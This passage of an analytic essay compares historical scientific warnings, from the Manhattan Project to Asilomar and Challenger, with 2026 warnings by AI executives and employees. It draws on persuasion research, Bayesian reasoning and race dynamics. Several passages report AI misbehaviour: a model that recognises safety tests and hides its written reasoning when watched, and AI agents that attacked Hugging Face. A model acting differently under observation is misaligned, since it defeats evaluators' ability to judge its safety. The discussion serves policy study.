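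Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton, thinks the danger is overstated because of the limits of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the superintelligence that Coxon and Hubinger fear will not come from the systems they worked on, and more time remains to prepare. LeCun has a stake in this too, since he now runs a company pursuing a different approach. His argument also does not address the nearer danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence in every respect to do so.

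Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, replied to the November essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban is a reasonable conclusion to draw from Hubinger's estimate, because few people would let a company continue a project when its own head of safety research put the chance of killing everyone above one in ten.

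### The response from government

State legislators took up the warnings faster than the federal government did. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". The Trump administration had been working against such state laws, and Scripps News described a common refrain in Washington that regulating AI meant surrendering to China, although China has its own AI regulations.

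President Trump rejected the argument of Amodei's September essay within two days, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. His administration then moved somewhat closer to the warners' position. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

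The government has accepted some of the warners' requests, mainly for outside scrutiny and a channel of communication with Beijing, but has refused to limit the pace of development. Punto Informatico says a law on AI development may have a better chance in the new Congress, where the Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could still veto it.

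## What decided how the earlier warnings were received

The six cases before AI ended differently. Biologists got most of what they asked for over recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria. The atomic scientists' post-war campaign won civilian but not international control of atomic energy. In the other three cases, the people in charge refused the main request.

| Case | Addressee | Request | Evidence available | Cost to the warner | Main objection | Immediate result | Later verdict |
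|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Secretary of War, president | Demonstrate the bomb, or publish terms, before using it | Known physics; forecasts about rival countries | Small for most; Groves tried to build a case against Szilard | Competence | Refused | Nearly right about the timing of the Soviet bomb; historians disagree about a demonstration |
| Atomic scientists' campaign, 1945–47 | Congress, the public | Civilian control; international control | Hiroshima; estimates of Soviet progress | Clearances and jobs for some, mostly later | Loyalty | Civilian control won, international control lost | Right that there was no lasting secret; disputed on the use of fear |
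| Hydrogen bomb designers, 1949–61 | Truman, Khrushchev | Renounce the bomb; later, stop testing | Secret calculations; no workable design until 1951 | Oppenheimer's clearance; little for Sakharov before 1968 | Competence, then loyalty | Refused | Disputed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fellow biologists, NIH | Defer two kinds of experiment until someone assessed the risk | A plausible mechanism; no measured risk | Delayed research | Interest | Accepted | Ordinary cloning was never very dangerous; the pause was reasonable |
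| Aerospace engineers, 1972–86 | Their managers | Repair the aircraft; wait for warmer weather | Earlier failures, a bench test, soot on the seals | Little for warning; Boisjoly suffered for testifying | Expense and lack of proof | Refused | Right about the part and how it would fail |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists, funders, governments | Do not create them | Experiments on mirror molecules; inference about whole cells | A long-term research goal | Too early to restrict | Known work stopped; some funders agreed | None yet |

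The standard objections to a warning are a poor guide to whether people acted on it. Applegate's superior accepted his facts but did not pass on the warning. Critics accused the molecular biologists of writing rules to suit themselves, but laboratories followed the rules.

### Five explanations

Warnings are easiest to act on when the people who hear them can make the recommended change themselves. Recombinant DNA fits this explanation best, because the signers of the 1974 letter and their readers were the people who would otherwise have done the experiments. The atomic scientists' post-war campaign fits it worst, because they had no votes in Congress but still stopped a bill that the administration supported. Control also has to be almost complete to be of much use. In 1939 Szilard could withhold his own results on fission but not those of the team in Paris, and Bethe could refuse to work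 on the hydrogen bomb but could not stop Teller from working on it.

Agreement among experts should help too, since officials who hear experts disagree can choose the advice they prefer. The Chicago scientists of 1945 are the best example. Franck's committee wanted a demonstration, but four more senior physicists said no demonstration would end the war, and the government had already made its plans. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Participants read about a scientist whose claim someone else disputed. Their trust in the scientist averaged 6.54 when the other person's expertise was unrelated to the claim and 5.83 when that person was an expert in the field.

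The campaign for international control of atomic energy fits worst. In September 1946, technical experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed that nothing technical prevented effective control, but the negotiations stalled because the two governments did not trust each other, and agreement about inspection methods could not fix that.

The post-war campaign is also the best evidence that small requests do better than large ones, because the same scientists made one of each to the same government. Civilian control, which they won, moved authority from one part of the American government to another. International control, which they did not win, would have required the United States to give up its bombs eventually and Stalin to hand over his uranium mines. Challenger fits this pattern worst, since Thiokol's engineers made the smallest request of any of these builders, at first suggesting a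 wait only until noon or the afternoon, and were still overruled.

The size of a request depends on how much the people who grant it have to give up. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria asked for a ban that might never end, but few laboratories were working towards the bacteria and no company was selling them. People who receive a warning also consider what they will have to agree to next time. Delaying the Challenger launch by a few hours would have been a small concession for NASA, but Mulloy thought that accepting the engineers' reasoning would mean accepting a temperature limit for every later flight.

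Evidence that others can check seems to have mattered most for mirror bacteria. The scientists published a long technical report, most of them had started out sceptical, and two microbiologists outside the group reached a similar conclusion with their own method. But good evidence was neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to succeed. The biologists of 1974 got their moratorium without any measurements of the risk. The aerospace engineers fit the explanation worst, because they had the best evidence of anyone in the table and still lost. A cargo door had already come off a DC-10 in flight, and Boisjoly could show his managers photographs of soot that had leaked past a seal.

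A powerful ally helped the atomic scientists win civilian control. Senator McMahon wrote a bill they liked, and Eisenhower supported them against a stronger military board. This explanation fits the hydrogen bomb least well. Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, took Sakharov's case against testing to Khrushchev in person and failed to persuade him. Replying that Kurchatov lacked power over this particular decision would make the explanation true by definition, since every successful warning reaches somebody able to act on it. The explanation is useful only if the ally can be identified before the result is known. At that point Kurchatov looked like a strong ally, and so did Ralph Bard, who sat on the committee that advised on using the atomic bomb in 1945.

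The results best fit the explanation that people heeded warnings when they controlled the decision and had little to lose by acting. In both biological cases, the people who had to stop the work could do so themselves, and it was not yet earning them money. Officials and managers who refused were trying to end a war or keep up with a rival country, or would have had to explain a repair or delay to a customer.

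### What six cases cannot prove

The two successes have too much in common to show which shared feature caused them. Both concerned biology, both began among colleagues who published openly, and neither involved a product on sale or a known race between governments. Five possible causes, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

With so few cases, an explanation can also fit by luck. Suppose five features had nothing to do with the results, and each was present in two of the six cases, chosen at random. There are 15 ways to choose two cases from six, so each feature would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two successes exactly. The chance that at least one of the five would match is 1 − (14/15)⁵, or about 29 per cent. The real risk is probably higher, because a historian who already knows the results has some freedom to decide whether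 a request was "small" or an ally "powerful".

The six cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent tests. Several of the Chicago scientists campaigned after the war, Oppenheimer had a part in all three nuclear cases, and the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria had Asilomar as a precedent.

Challenger shows that competent engineers with specific evidence don't always prevail, even when the people they are warning could easily wait, though one case is not enough to establish how often such engineers fail.

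### Experiments on speakers with an interest

Researchers can't test how a less suspicious Groves would have responded in 1945, but they can assign the same speech to different speakers and measure how many people each one persuades. Many of these experiments concern the interest objection, because they test whether listeners give more weight to someone who argues against his own apparent interest.

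*Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings, and thought so more strongly when the scientist argued for a particular solution. Compton's advice that scientists keep their facts separate from their politics might therefore have reduced suspicion of their motives, but it would not have removed it.

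In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams compared arguments about law enforcement that they attributed to different speakers. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion*, a criminal, who would normally want weaker courts, was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. People could not explain his position by self-interest, so they were more inclined to think he had good reasons for it.

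*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) about a polluted river in a small western town. The town's main company could change its waste disposal quickly, at some risk to its finances, or gradually, at the risk of polluting the river permanently. Participants read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who took the environmental side. Some learned that he had previously worked either with industry or with environmental groups. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

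The lawyer was less persuasive when his background or his audience had led people to expect an environmental speech. Participants thought a lawyer with environmental ties was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. They thought a lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere, which the researchers called reporting bias.

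Giving up a job to speak is a good answer to a charge of reporting bias, but not to a charge of knowledge bias, because someone who has spent years among colleagues with the same fears may have come to share them without good evidence.

The effect is not entirely reliable. Wood notes that some earlier experiments had failed to find it, and few had checked what listeners expected the speaker to say. In one from 1968, a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also suspected that listeners who strongly disagreed with a speaker might refuse to believe that the facts had led him to his view, even if it was a surprising one for him to hold. If so, making a sacrifice might not win over a determined opponent.

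Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested a case closer to a builder's warning. They showed 494 Americans online a slide from a talk by an invented scientist about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The scientist concluded either that the chemical harms people or that it does not. On some slides he also said that either economic growth or public health should be a national priority. Participants then rated him on seven-point scales for qualities such as honesty and competence.

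Among participants who themselves put public health first, a scientist who declared for public health and then found the chemical harmful scored 0.63 points lower on credibility than one who reached the same conclusion without declaring any values. If he declared for public health but found the chemical harmless, he lost almost nothing. A scientist who declared for economic growth lost 1.16 points when he found it harmless and 0.79 when he found it harmful. Reaching a conclusion that went against his declared values therefore reduced the credibility a scientist lost by declaring them, but it did not make him more credible than one who declared none. In a second experiment, where the scientist recommended a policy, the evidence that such conclusions help was weaker.

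Other researchers repeated the first experiment in 2021 with 988 people and found no clear sign that declaring values reduced trust overall. They confirmed that participants trusted a scientist who found the chemical harmful about one point more than one who found it harmless. Members of the public may therefore be inclined to trust warnings about chemicals, at least when they have nothing to lose by believing them, unlike a manager who would have to pay for a new cargo door.

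Exposing a critic's conflict of interest seems to help the person who gave the warning only slightly. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, average trust in the scientist rose from 6.05 to 6.32 when the critic had a conflict of interest. The critic's expertise had a much larger effect, and only participants who knew more about science responded to either.

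Admitting doubt does not always weaken a warning. According to *No harm in being self-corrective*, researchers who described their earlier findings as fragile and preliminary were as credible as researchers who made no such comment, while those who presented their findings as definite lost credibility. But when Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern about the O-rings, the managers on the call treated his doubt as a reason to go ahead. They had to decide whether to launch, whereas participants in the experiment were judging whether a researcher was trustworthy.

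### How far a warning should move a listener

Listeners should ask how many times more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. They can then multiply the odds they gave the danger before the warning by this number, called the likelihood ratio, to get the odds after it. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a warning is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, hearing one raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the builder gave up something valuable to speak, and that kind of warning is ten times as likely when the danger is real, the odds rise to 10 to 9 instead, a probability of 10/19, or about 53 per cent.

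In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, 100 are dangerous. Builders warn about 40 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones, so 40 of the 220 warnings, or 18 per cent, are correct. If giving a warning meant losing their jobs, half of the 40 builders who warned about dangerous technologies would keep quiet because they couldn't afford to speak, though all 40 were sincere. That would leave 20 correct warnings. Of the 180 who warned about safe technologies, 144 wanted attention or money and would also keep quiet. The other 36 were honestly mistaken, and half of them would still speak, leaving 18 false warnings. So 20 of the 38 remaining warnings, or 53 per cent, would be correct.

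The sacrifice raised the ratio from two to ten by deterring people who did not believe their own warnings. If all 180 false warnings had been honest mistakes, half of the builders who gave them would still have spoken, and 20 of the 110 warnings made at a sacrifice would have been correct, which at 18 per cent is no better than before. A sacrifice should therefore impress a listener who suspects the warner of lying, but not one who only suspects a mistake.

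Silence from builders is weak evidence of safety in this example. They made no sacrifice to warn about 80 of the dangerous technologies and 882 of the safe ones. The absence of such a warning lowers the probability of danger only from 10 per cent to about 8, because builders usually don't make that sacrifice even when the danger is real.

The ratio also depends on whether the warner is in a position to know. Thompson had tested the rubber himself, so he was much less likely to fear cold seals if they were safe. The ratio is low for someone who warns about every new technology, because they would have warned either way. A long list of signatures adds less than it seems to when the signers all relied on the same report. Anyone who can examine the evidence directly should mostly judge that, since the ratio matters most to people who have only the warning to go on.

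A warning should usually worry the listener less if the builder keeps working on the technology, but it should still worry them somewhat. For the ordinary warning with a ratio of two, suppose that 60 per cent of builders who warn about a real danger keep building, compared with 90 per cent of those who warn about an imaginary one. The second group is more likely to continue because it includes the people who never believed the warning. The ratio for a builder who warns and carries on is then 2 × 60/90, or about 1.3, which raises the probability that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 13. For a builder who warns and quits, the ratio is 2 × 40/10, or 8, which raises the probability to about 47 per cent.

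Continuing to build would cancel a warning's value as evidence entirely only if people who warned about a real danger were half as likely to keep building as the others. The difference is probably smaller in many cases, because sincere people often have reasons to stay. Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb programme partly in the hope of proving the weapon impossible, and Boisjoly was trying to fix the seals.

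### Which warnings people remember

People remember a warning best when a disaster follows it. Boisjoly's memorandum of July 1985 became famous because a presidential commission investigated the loss of Challenger. If the joint had held until Thiokol redesigned it, the memorandum would probably have stayed in a filing cabinet, like many others engineers have written about parts that never failed.

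This can badly distort the record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers write 1,000 serious warnings and disaster follows 50 of them. Historians later learn of 40 of those 50, but only 19 of the other 950. Disaster followed 68 per cent of the warnings they know about (40 of 59), but only 5 per cent of all the warnings. The managers received all 1,000 and could not yet tell which 50 to worry about. They might still have been wrong to ignore a warning with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, but their mistake would be less obvious than it looks in the histories.

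The other distortion works against the warners, because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. If 100 technologies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a precaution cuts this to 1 per cent, it prevents nine disasters on average, but nobody can say which technologies would have caused them. On average, 99 of the 100 technologies cause no disaster, as someone who thought there was no danger would have predicted.

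Together these distortions make rejected warnings look right and accepted ones look unnecessary. In the table, the engineers whose managers overruled them are the most clearly vindicated, while the biologists who got their moratorium seem to have worried too much. Someone who took the table at face value might conclude that people listen only to false alarms.

Relaxing a precaution in stages, as the NIH did with gene cloning, can provide some of the missing evidence. This is sensible when the first accident is likely to be small enough to contain, but it would be reckless with mirror bacteria, where the first accident might be irreversible.

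## Where frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Almost every unusual feature of the AI warnings also appears in at least one earlier case, but no earlier case combined them all. Executives who run the companies building AI warn about it in public, and they and their employees hold shares in those companies. The executives fear both what the systems might do on their own and what people might do with them. They give competition, especially with China, as a reason to keep building, and they want governments to carry out much of what they recommend.

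### Control and money

James Franck couldn't stop the Manhattan Project and Roger Boisjoly couldn't stop the shuttle launch, so their sincerity isn't in doubt just because the work went on. Amodei, by contrast, could order Anthropic to stop training new models. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky made this objection to "Pacing the Frontier": "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). His objection applies to the executives who signed, but most of the other signers, like Boisjoly, don't have the authority to stop the work.

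Paul Berg is the best counterexample, because he ran his own laboratory and gave up his own experiment in 1971. But he lost less by stopping than an AI company would. He lost his lead in gene cloning but kept his post, his other research and his standing in the field. A company that stopped training models would soon lose customers and staff, and with them much of its influence over how others build AI. Amodei's decision to continue is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than the same decision by Berg would have been.

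The financial stakes are also much larger than in the earlier cases. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, Anthropic's share offering took place on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI development. Recombinant DNA also attracted commercial interest in the 1970s. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed the recombinant DNA letter while Stanford was preparing to patent their technique, and Cobb notes that scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended Asilomar. But in 1975 nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA, and no investors were waiting for a return.

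Jacob Coxon is a different kind of counterexample, because he gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. According to Mowshowitz, Coxon also pledged in November to donate his equity, presumably what he still held in OpenAI.

The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) lists four motives that a cynic might suspect behind the executives' calls for a slowdown. They might want relief from a very expensive race, a cartel with friendly regulators, a way to head off outside regulation, or recognition that they matter to national security. A company trying to head off regulation would be unlikely to propose that regulators be able to block its training runs, as Amodei did in November, though one seeking relief from the race or a cartel might. The newspaper considers the suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, noting that governments already regulate banking, drug manufacture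 and nuclear energy. Large drug companies probably benefit from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, but drugs still need to be tested to protect patients.

### Public warnings about private systems

AI executives publish their warnings in essays, whereas Szilard's petition stayed secret until 1958, Oppenheimer's committee gave its advice in secret, and Dan Applegate wrote only to his superior. The biologists of 1974 also went public, in *Science*, but their readers could repeat the experiments and check the reasoning. Outsiders can't examine a model that a company has not released, so they read the warning without most of the evidence for it.

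Public statements are also a poor guide to how a company behaves. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) that competition had several times forced AI teams to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a rival.

The fear that AI systems will do harm by themselves has a counterpart in biology but not in the nuclear cases, since a bomb does nothing until someone uses it. Recombinant bacteria could have multiplied and spread after an accident, and so could mirror bacteria. But an AI model, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told the model that someone was reading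 its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. Rodriguez also reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the kind of evidence that reassured the biologists, who could feed altered bacteria to mice and see whether the mice became infected. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure. By the rule used earlier for gene cloning, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. If it recognised half of the tests, and would have passed those however it behaves elsewhere, only 500 count and the limit rises to 6 in 1,000. That would be tolerable, but it would be much worse if the model recognised the tests that matter most, such as those that give it a chance to escape, because testers would then learn almost nothing from running more of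 them.

### The letters of 1974 and 2026

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (July 1974) and "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) both raised concerns about research that the signers or their colleagues were doing. Both admitted that the signers could not predict the results.

| Term | Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 11 scientists on a National Academy of Sciences committee | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day, and more later |
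| Work stopped on signing | Two types of experiment | None |
| Duration | Open-ended; about seven months in practice | None, because nothing stopped |
| Condition for resuming | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading | None |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; the signers asked the NIH for an advisory committee to write guidelines | None yet; the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools |

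"Pacing the Frontier" resembles the 1974 signers' requests for an NIH committee and an international meeting. It has no equivalent of their request to defer experiments, which the biologists called "First, and most important".

The biologists who signed the letter could promise to defer the experiments because they were the ones doing them. Four of the eleven, Cohen, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, appear in the letter's references as people who had already joined DNA in this way. They asked colleagues "not to initiate" the experiments, so they gave up mostly future work. Their conditions for resuming were vague. Near the beginning of the letter they wanted the hazards "better evaluated", but by the end they required only attempts to evaluate them and "some resolution" of the open questions. The moratorium did not last long, partly because they had also proposed a meeting early the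 next year.

The AI signers gave up nothing by signing their letter. That doesn't make it insincere, because they were asking for a way to slow down later. One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment on the letter, writing that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Coxon, who also signed according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, resigned six weeks later.

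The executives could probably have announced some steps of their own when they signed in July. Anthropic has since taken two without an international agreement. It adopted its 14-day wait for new models in November, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

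A long deferral would have been much harder for the companies than for the biologists, who deferred only two kinds of experiment and left most of their field unaffected. "Pacing the Frontier" raises concerns about automated AI research, which Anthropic already relies on heavily. According to a company figure reported by Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. A rule like Anthropic's would disrupt work less than this suggests, because staff can keep using the previous model while they study the new one. But if the new model would greatly speed up research, each extra week of waiting would hold back a lot of progress.

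### Why the request went to government

The atomic scientists also lobbied the US government, but in 1945 they wanted it to restrain itself, whereas the AI companies want it to restrain them and their competitors. The biologists of 1974 are a closer precedent, since they asked the NIH to write rules for the biologists' own experiments. In 1977, though, many biologists lobbied against binding legislation, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei is asking for.

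The companies have a legal reason to involve the government. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, a problem that university biologists did not have. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had published advice for companies on reducing this risk, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The antitrust risk is a good reason to ask the government to approve a joint slowdown, but it doesn't prevent one company from slowing down by itself.

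The American government can already restrict or delay the release of a model. Fortune (2026) reported that in the two months before the letter, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use the models, but they would not necessarily stop a company from privately using a model to build the next one, which is what the signers feared most. They also don't bind developers in China.

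### Asilomar as a collective-action problem

In October 2026 the American broadcaster NPR suggested Asilomar as a guide for the AI companies. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the companies' difficulty as a collective-action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, a summary of Fountain's report, says that the biologists solved a similar problem.

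Fountain is right that the problems were similar. Berg stopped alone in 1971, and Cohen and Boyer overtook him. In 1974 all three signed the same letter, so none of them had to fear falling behind the other two. The agreement held partly because a biologist who broke it in secret would have gained little. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author.

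An AI company can secretly break a pause and profit by using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it gains 5 and its rival gains 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If a developer that breaks a pause has a chance *p* of being caught and losing 4, cheating on a rival that pauses gains it 5 − 4*p* on average, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above one half. The biologists needed to publish, which kept *p* high. AI companies would need inspectors to keep it high, so it makes sense that Amodei's first step was to admit outside evaluators.

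The biologists were also under more pressure to agree than AI companies are. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, recalled telling them that if they did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in" (Michigan Public, 2025). That threat is weaker for AI companies because President Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, though the new Congress may revive the threat.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is more doubtful about the precedent, arguing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can hold back for a few weeks. But Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a rule, one careless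 company could lower the standard for the others.

### Szilard's race and the AI race

In 1939 Szilard wanted the United States to work on a bomb because Germany might build one first. Amodei said in 2025 that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risked losing control of AI and building too slowly might let authoritarian countries win. Strauss and Teller also argued from a rival's progress in 1949, so this argument dates back to the nuclear cases, and only the biological cases lack it.

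Szilard's reason for building the bomb disappeared before anyone had tested one. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of having a bomb in time for the war, and in late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test. Joseph Rotblat had already left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The laboratories kept working at full speed, and officials were by then thinking about Japan and the Soviet Union. Szilard opposed using the bomb on Japanese cities, but neither he nor the rest of Franck's committee asked anyone to stop making it.

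Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, uses this history to warn people in AI that they may be wrong to think they are in a race. His other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans around 1960 believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. The warning is useful, but Szilard's original fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, and nobody in America could know in 1939 that the German project would fail. The worse mistake was continuing the programme unchanged after the evidence changed.

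AI companies know more about their rivals than Szilard did, because anyone can test a Chinese model once it is on sale. In his November essay, Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That race is real, but outsiders can learn little from his estimate about what Chinese developers keep private, or whether they are trying to build AI that improves itself.

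For frontier AI, the equivalent of Germany's defeat would be reliable evidence that no Chinese developer could build a dangerous system soon, for example because Chinese companies had fallen years behind or Beijing had accepted limits that inspectors could check. Even then the work might continue. Amodei also gives the benefits of AI as a reason to build it, and he refers to authoritarian states in general, so one country's withdrawal might not satisfy him. The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that companies should say in advance what evidence about their rivals would persuade them to slow down, because by the time it arrives they will have staff, investors and customers who want them to continue.

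Frontier AI also involves two races, one between the United States and China and one among the American companies. People tend to treat them as one. The economist Christian Catalini asked of the July letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This is a serious objection to a slowdown by every American company, but a much weaker one to a slowdown by a single company. If only Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google would keep the American lead. Competition with those companies is the main reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but it is not an objection to a law that slows all three. A company can reject every proposal by citing China against a joint slowdown and its American rivals against stopping alone. Szilard didn't have this choice of arguments, because the United States had only one bomb project.

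Even the stronger version of the race argument has to be weighed against the danger of going fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month delay by all American companies would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent and raise the chance that an authoritarian state takes the lead from 20 to 22 per cent. The delay would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than twice as bad as the authoritarian lead. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction, as many of the warners do, would readily judge it that much worse.

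### Other precedents for governing AI

In *Moratorias a la ciencia*, published in El Español, the Spanish historian of science José Manuel Sánchez Ron contrasts the scientists behind Asilomar with the very rich businessmen who now warn about AI. He welcomes their proposal to slow down, but fears that business and geopolitics control the technology. His contrast is too sharp, since the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" included several companies' chief scientists, Amodei began his career as a biologist, and Boyer went on from Asilomar to found Genentech.

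Sánchez Ron is more convincing when he says that only the companies know and control the techniques they are warning about. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson had the plasmid group's proposals in front of him, so he could tell the group that it knew too little about epidemics. An outside expert who doubts an AI company's account of an unreleased model usually has to rely on what the company chooses to reveal. Sánchez Ron also describes a consequence for the company that the comparison with 1974 leaves out. By his account, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for war, and the government came to regard it as a national security risk, so the loyalty objection can be raised against a company as well as a scientist.

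An essay in Observer (2026) argues that a better precedent is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where ordinary citizens reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976, and proposes similar assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries. But the Cambridge board's advice had force because Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in the city, and the council could refuse. A town can refuse a data centre, but the company can build it somewhere else and offer the same model to the town's residents. Citizens' assemblies on AI would need a national or state government willing to act on their recommendations.

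The essay also contrasts AI with recombinant DNA, which it calls "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories". The contrast is accurate about how widely people use the two technologies, but misleading about who can build them. Gene cloning was cheap enough to spread quickly through the world's universities, while only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so in that respect regulators have an easier job now than in 1976.

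Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for its lessons about AI, found that radical proposals for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Musk's response to Amodei, which he qualified almost at once, is a recent example. According to Fortune, some experts want a deal on AI modelled on nuclear arms control, with each side able to verify the other's compliance. In 1946 technical experts from both sides agreed that effective control was possible, but the talks still failed. The 2026 signers say the world does not yet have the technical tools, so AI negotiators would have to solve a technical problem before they reached the political one.

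Katja Grace, an AI researcher, wrote case studies of both Szilard and Asilomar as early attempts to reduce a technological risk. In *The Asilomar Conference*, she separates questions that people often confuse, including whether the predictions were correct, whether they were reasonable at the time, and whether the plan would have helped if the danger had been as great as feared. The last question is hard to answer about "Pacing the Frontier". Rodriguez reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. The talks on the Baruch Plan lasted almost two years before the UN commission declared a deadlock. If the co-founder is right and diplomacy moves no faster now, the tools will arrive too late unless companies slow down while governments develop them.

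### How the comparisons can mislead

Comparisons with 1945 can make AI executives look better than they should. The physicist Max Tegmark told Pillay that some of them were facing an "Oppenheimer moment", in which builders realise they are losing control of what they have made. He was thinking of the scene in the film about Oppenheimer where the military takes the bombs away. But the executives still have their models and largely decide what to do with them. People admire the Chicago scientists partly because they did not stand to get rich from the bomb and argued against using it when officials did not want to hear from them. Amodei is more like Szilard in 1939, who feared a weapon and wanted his own side to build it first, a defensible position but not the one people remember him for.

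Comparisons with Asilomar can flatter the companies in a similar way. Hurlbut calls the conference's reputation "near-mythic", and a chief executive who invokes it may get credit for the restraint of people who had stopped their experiments.

Homeland Security News Wire compares the AI race to Boeing's 737 Max, whose limitations the company hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will regulate themselves well under pressure. But Boeing played down a danger, while the AI companies are drawing attention to one, so the comparison is a poor reason to doubt their warnings.

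In the 1970s, almost every large university had experts on gene cloning. By contrast, most people who have worked with the newest AI models before release work for the companies that made them, and many own shares. Ignoring all warnings from people with a financial stake would leave very few informed witnesses. Applegate was worried about Convair's liability when he wrote his memorandum, but his warning about the door was correct.
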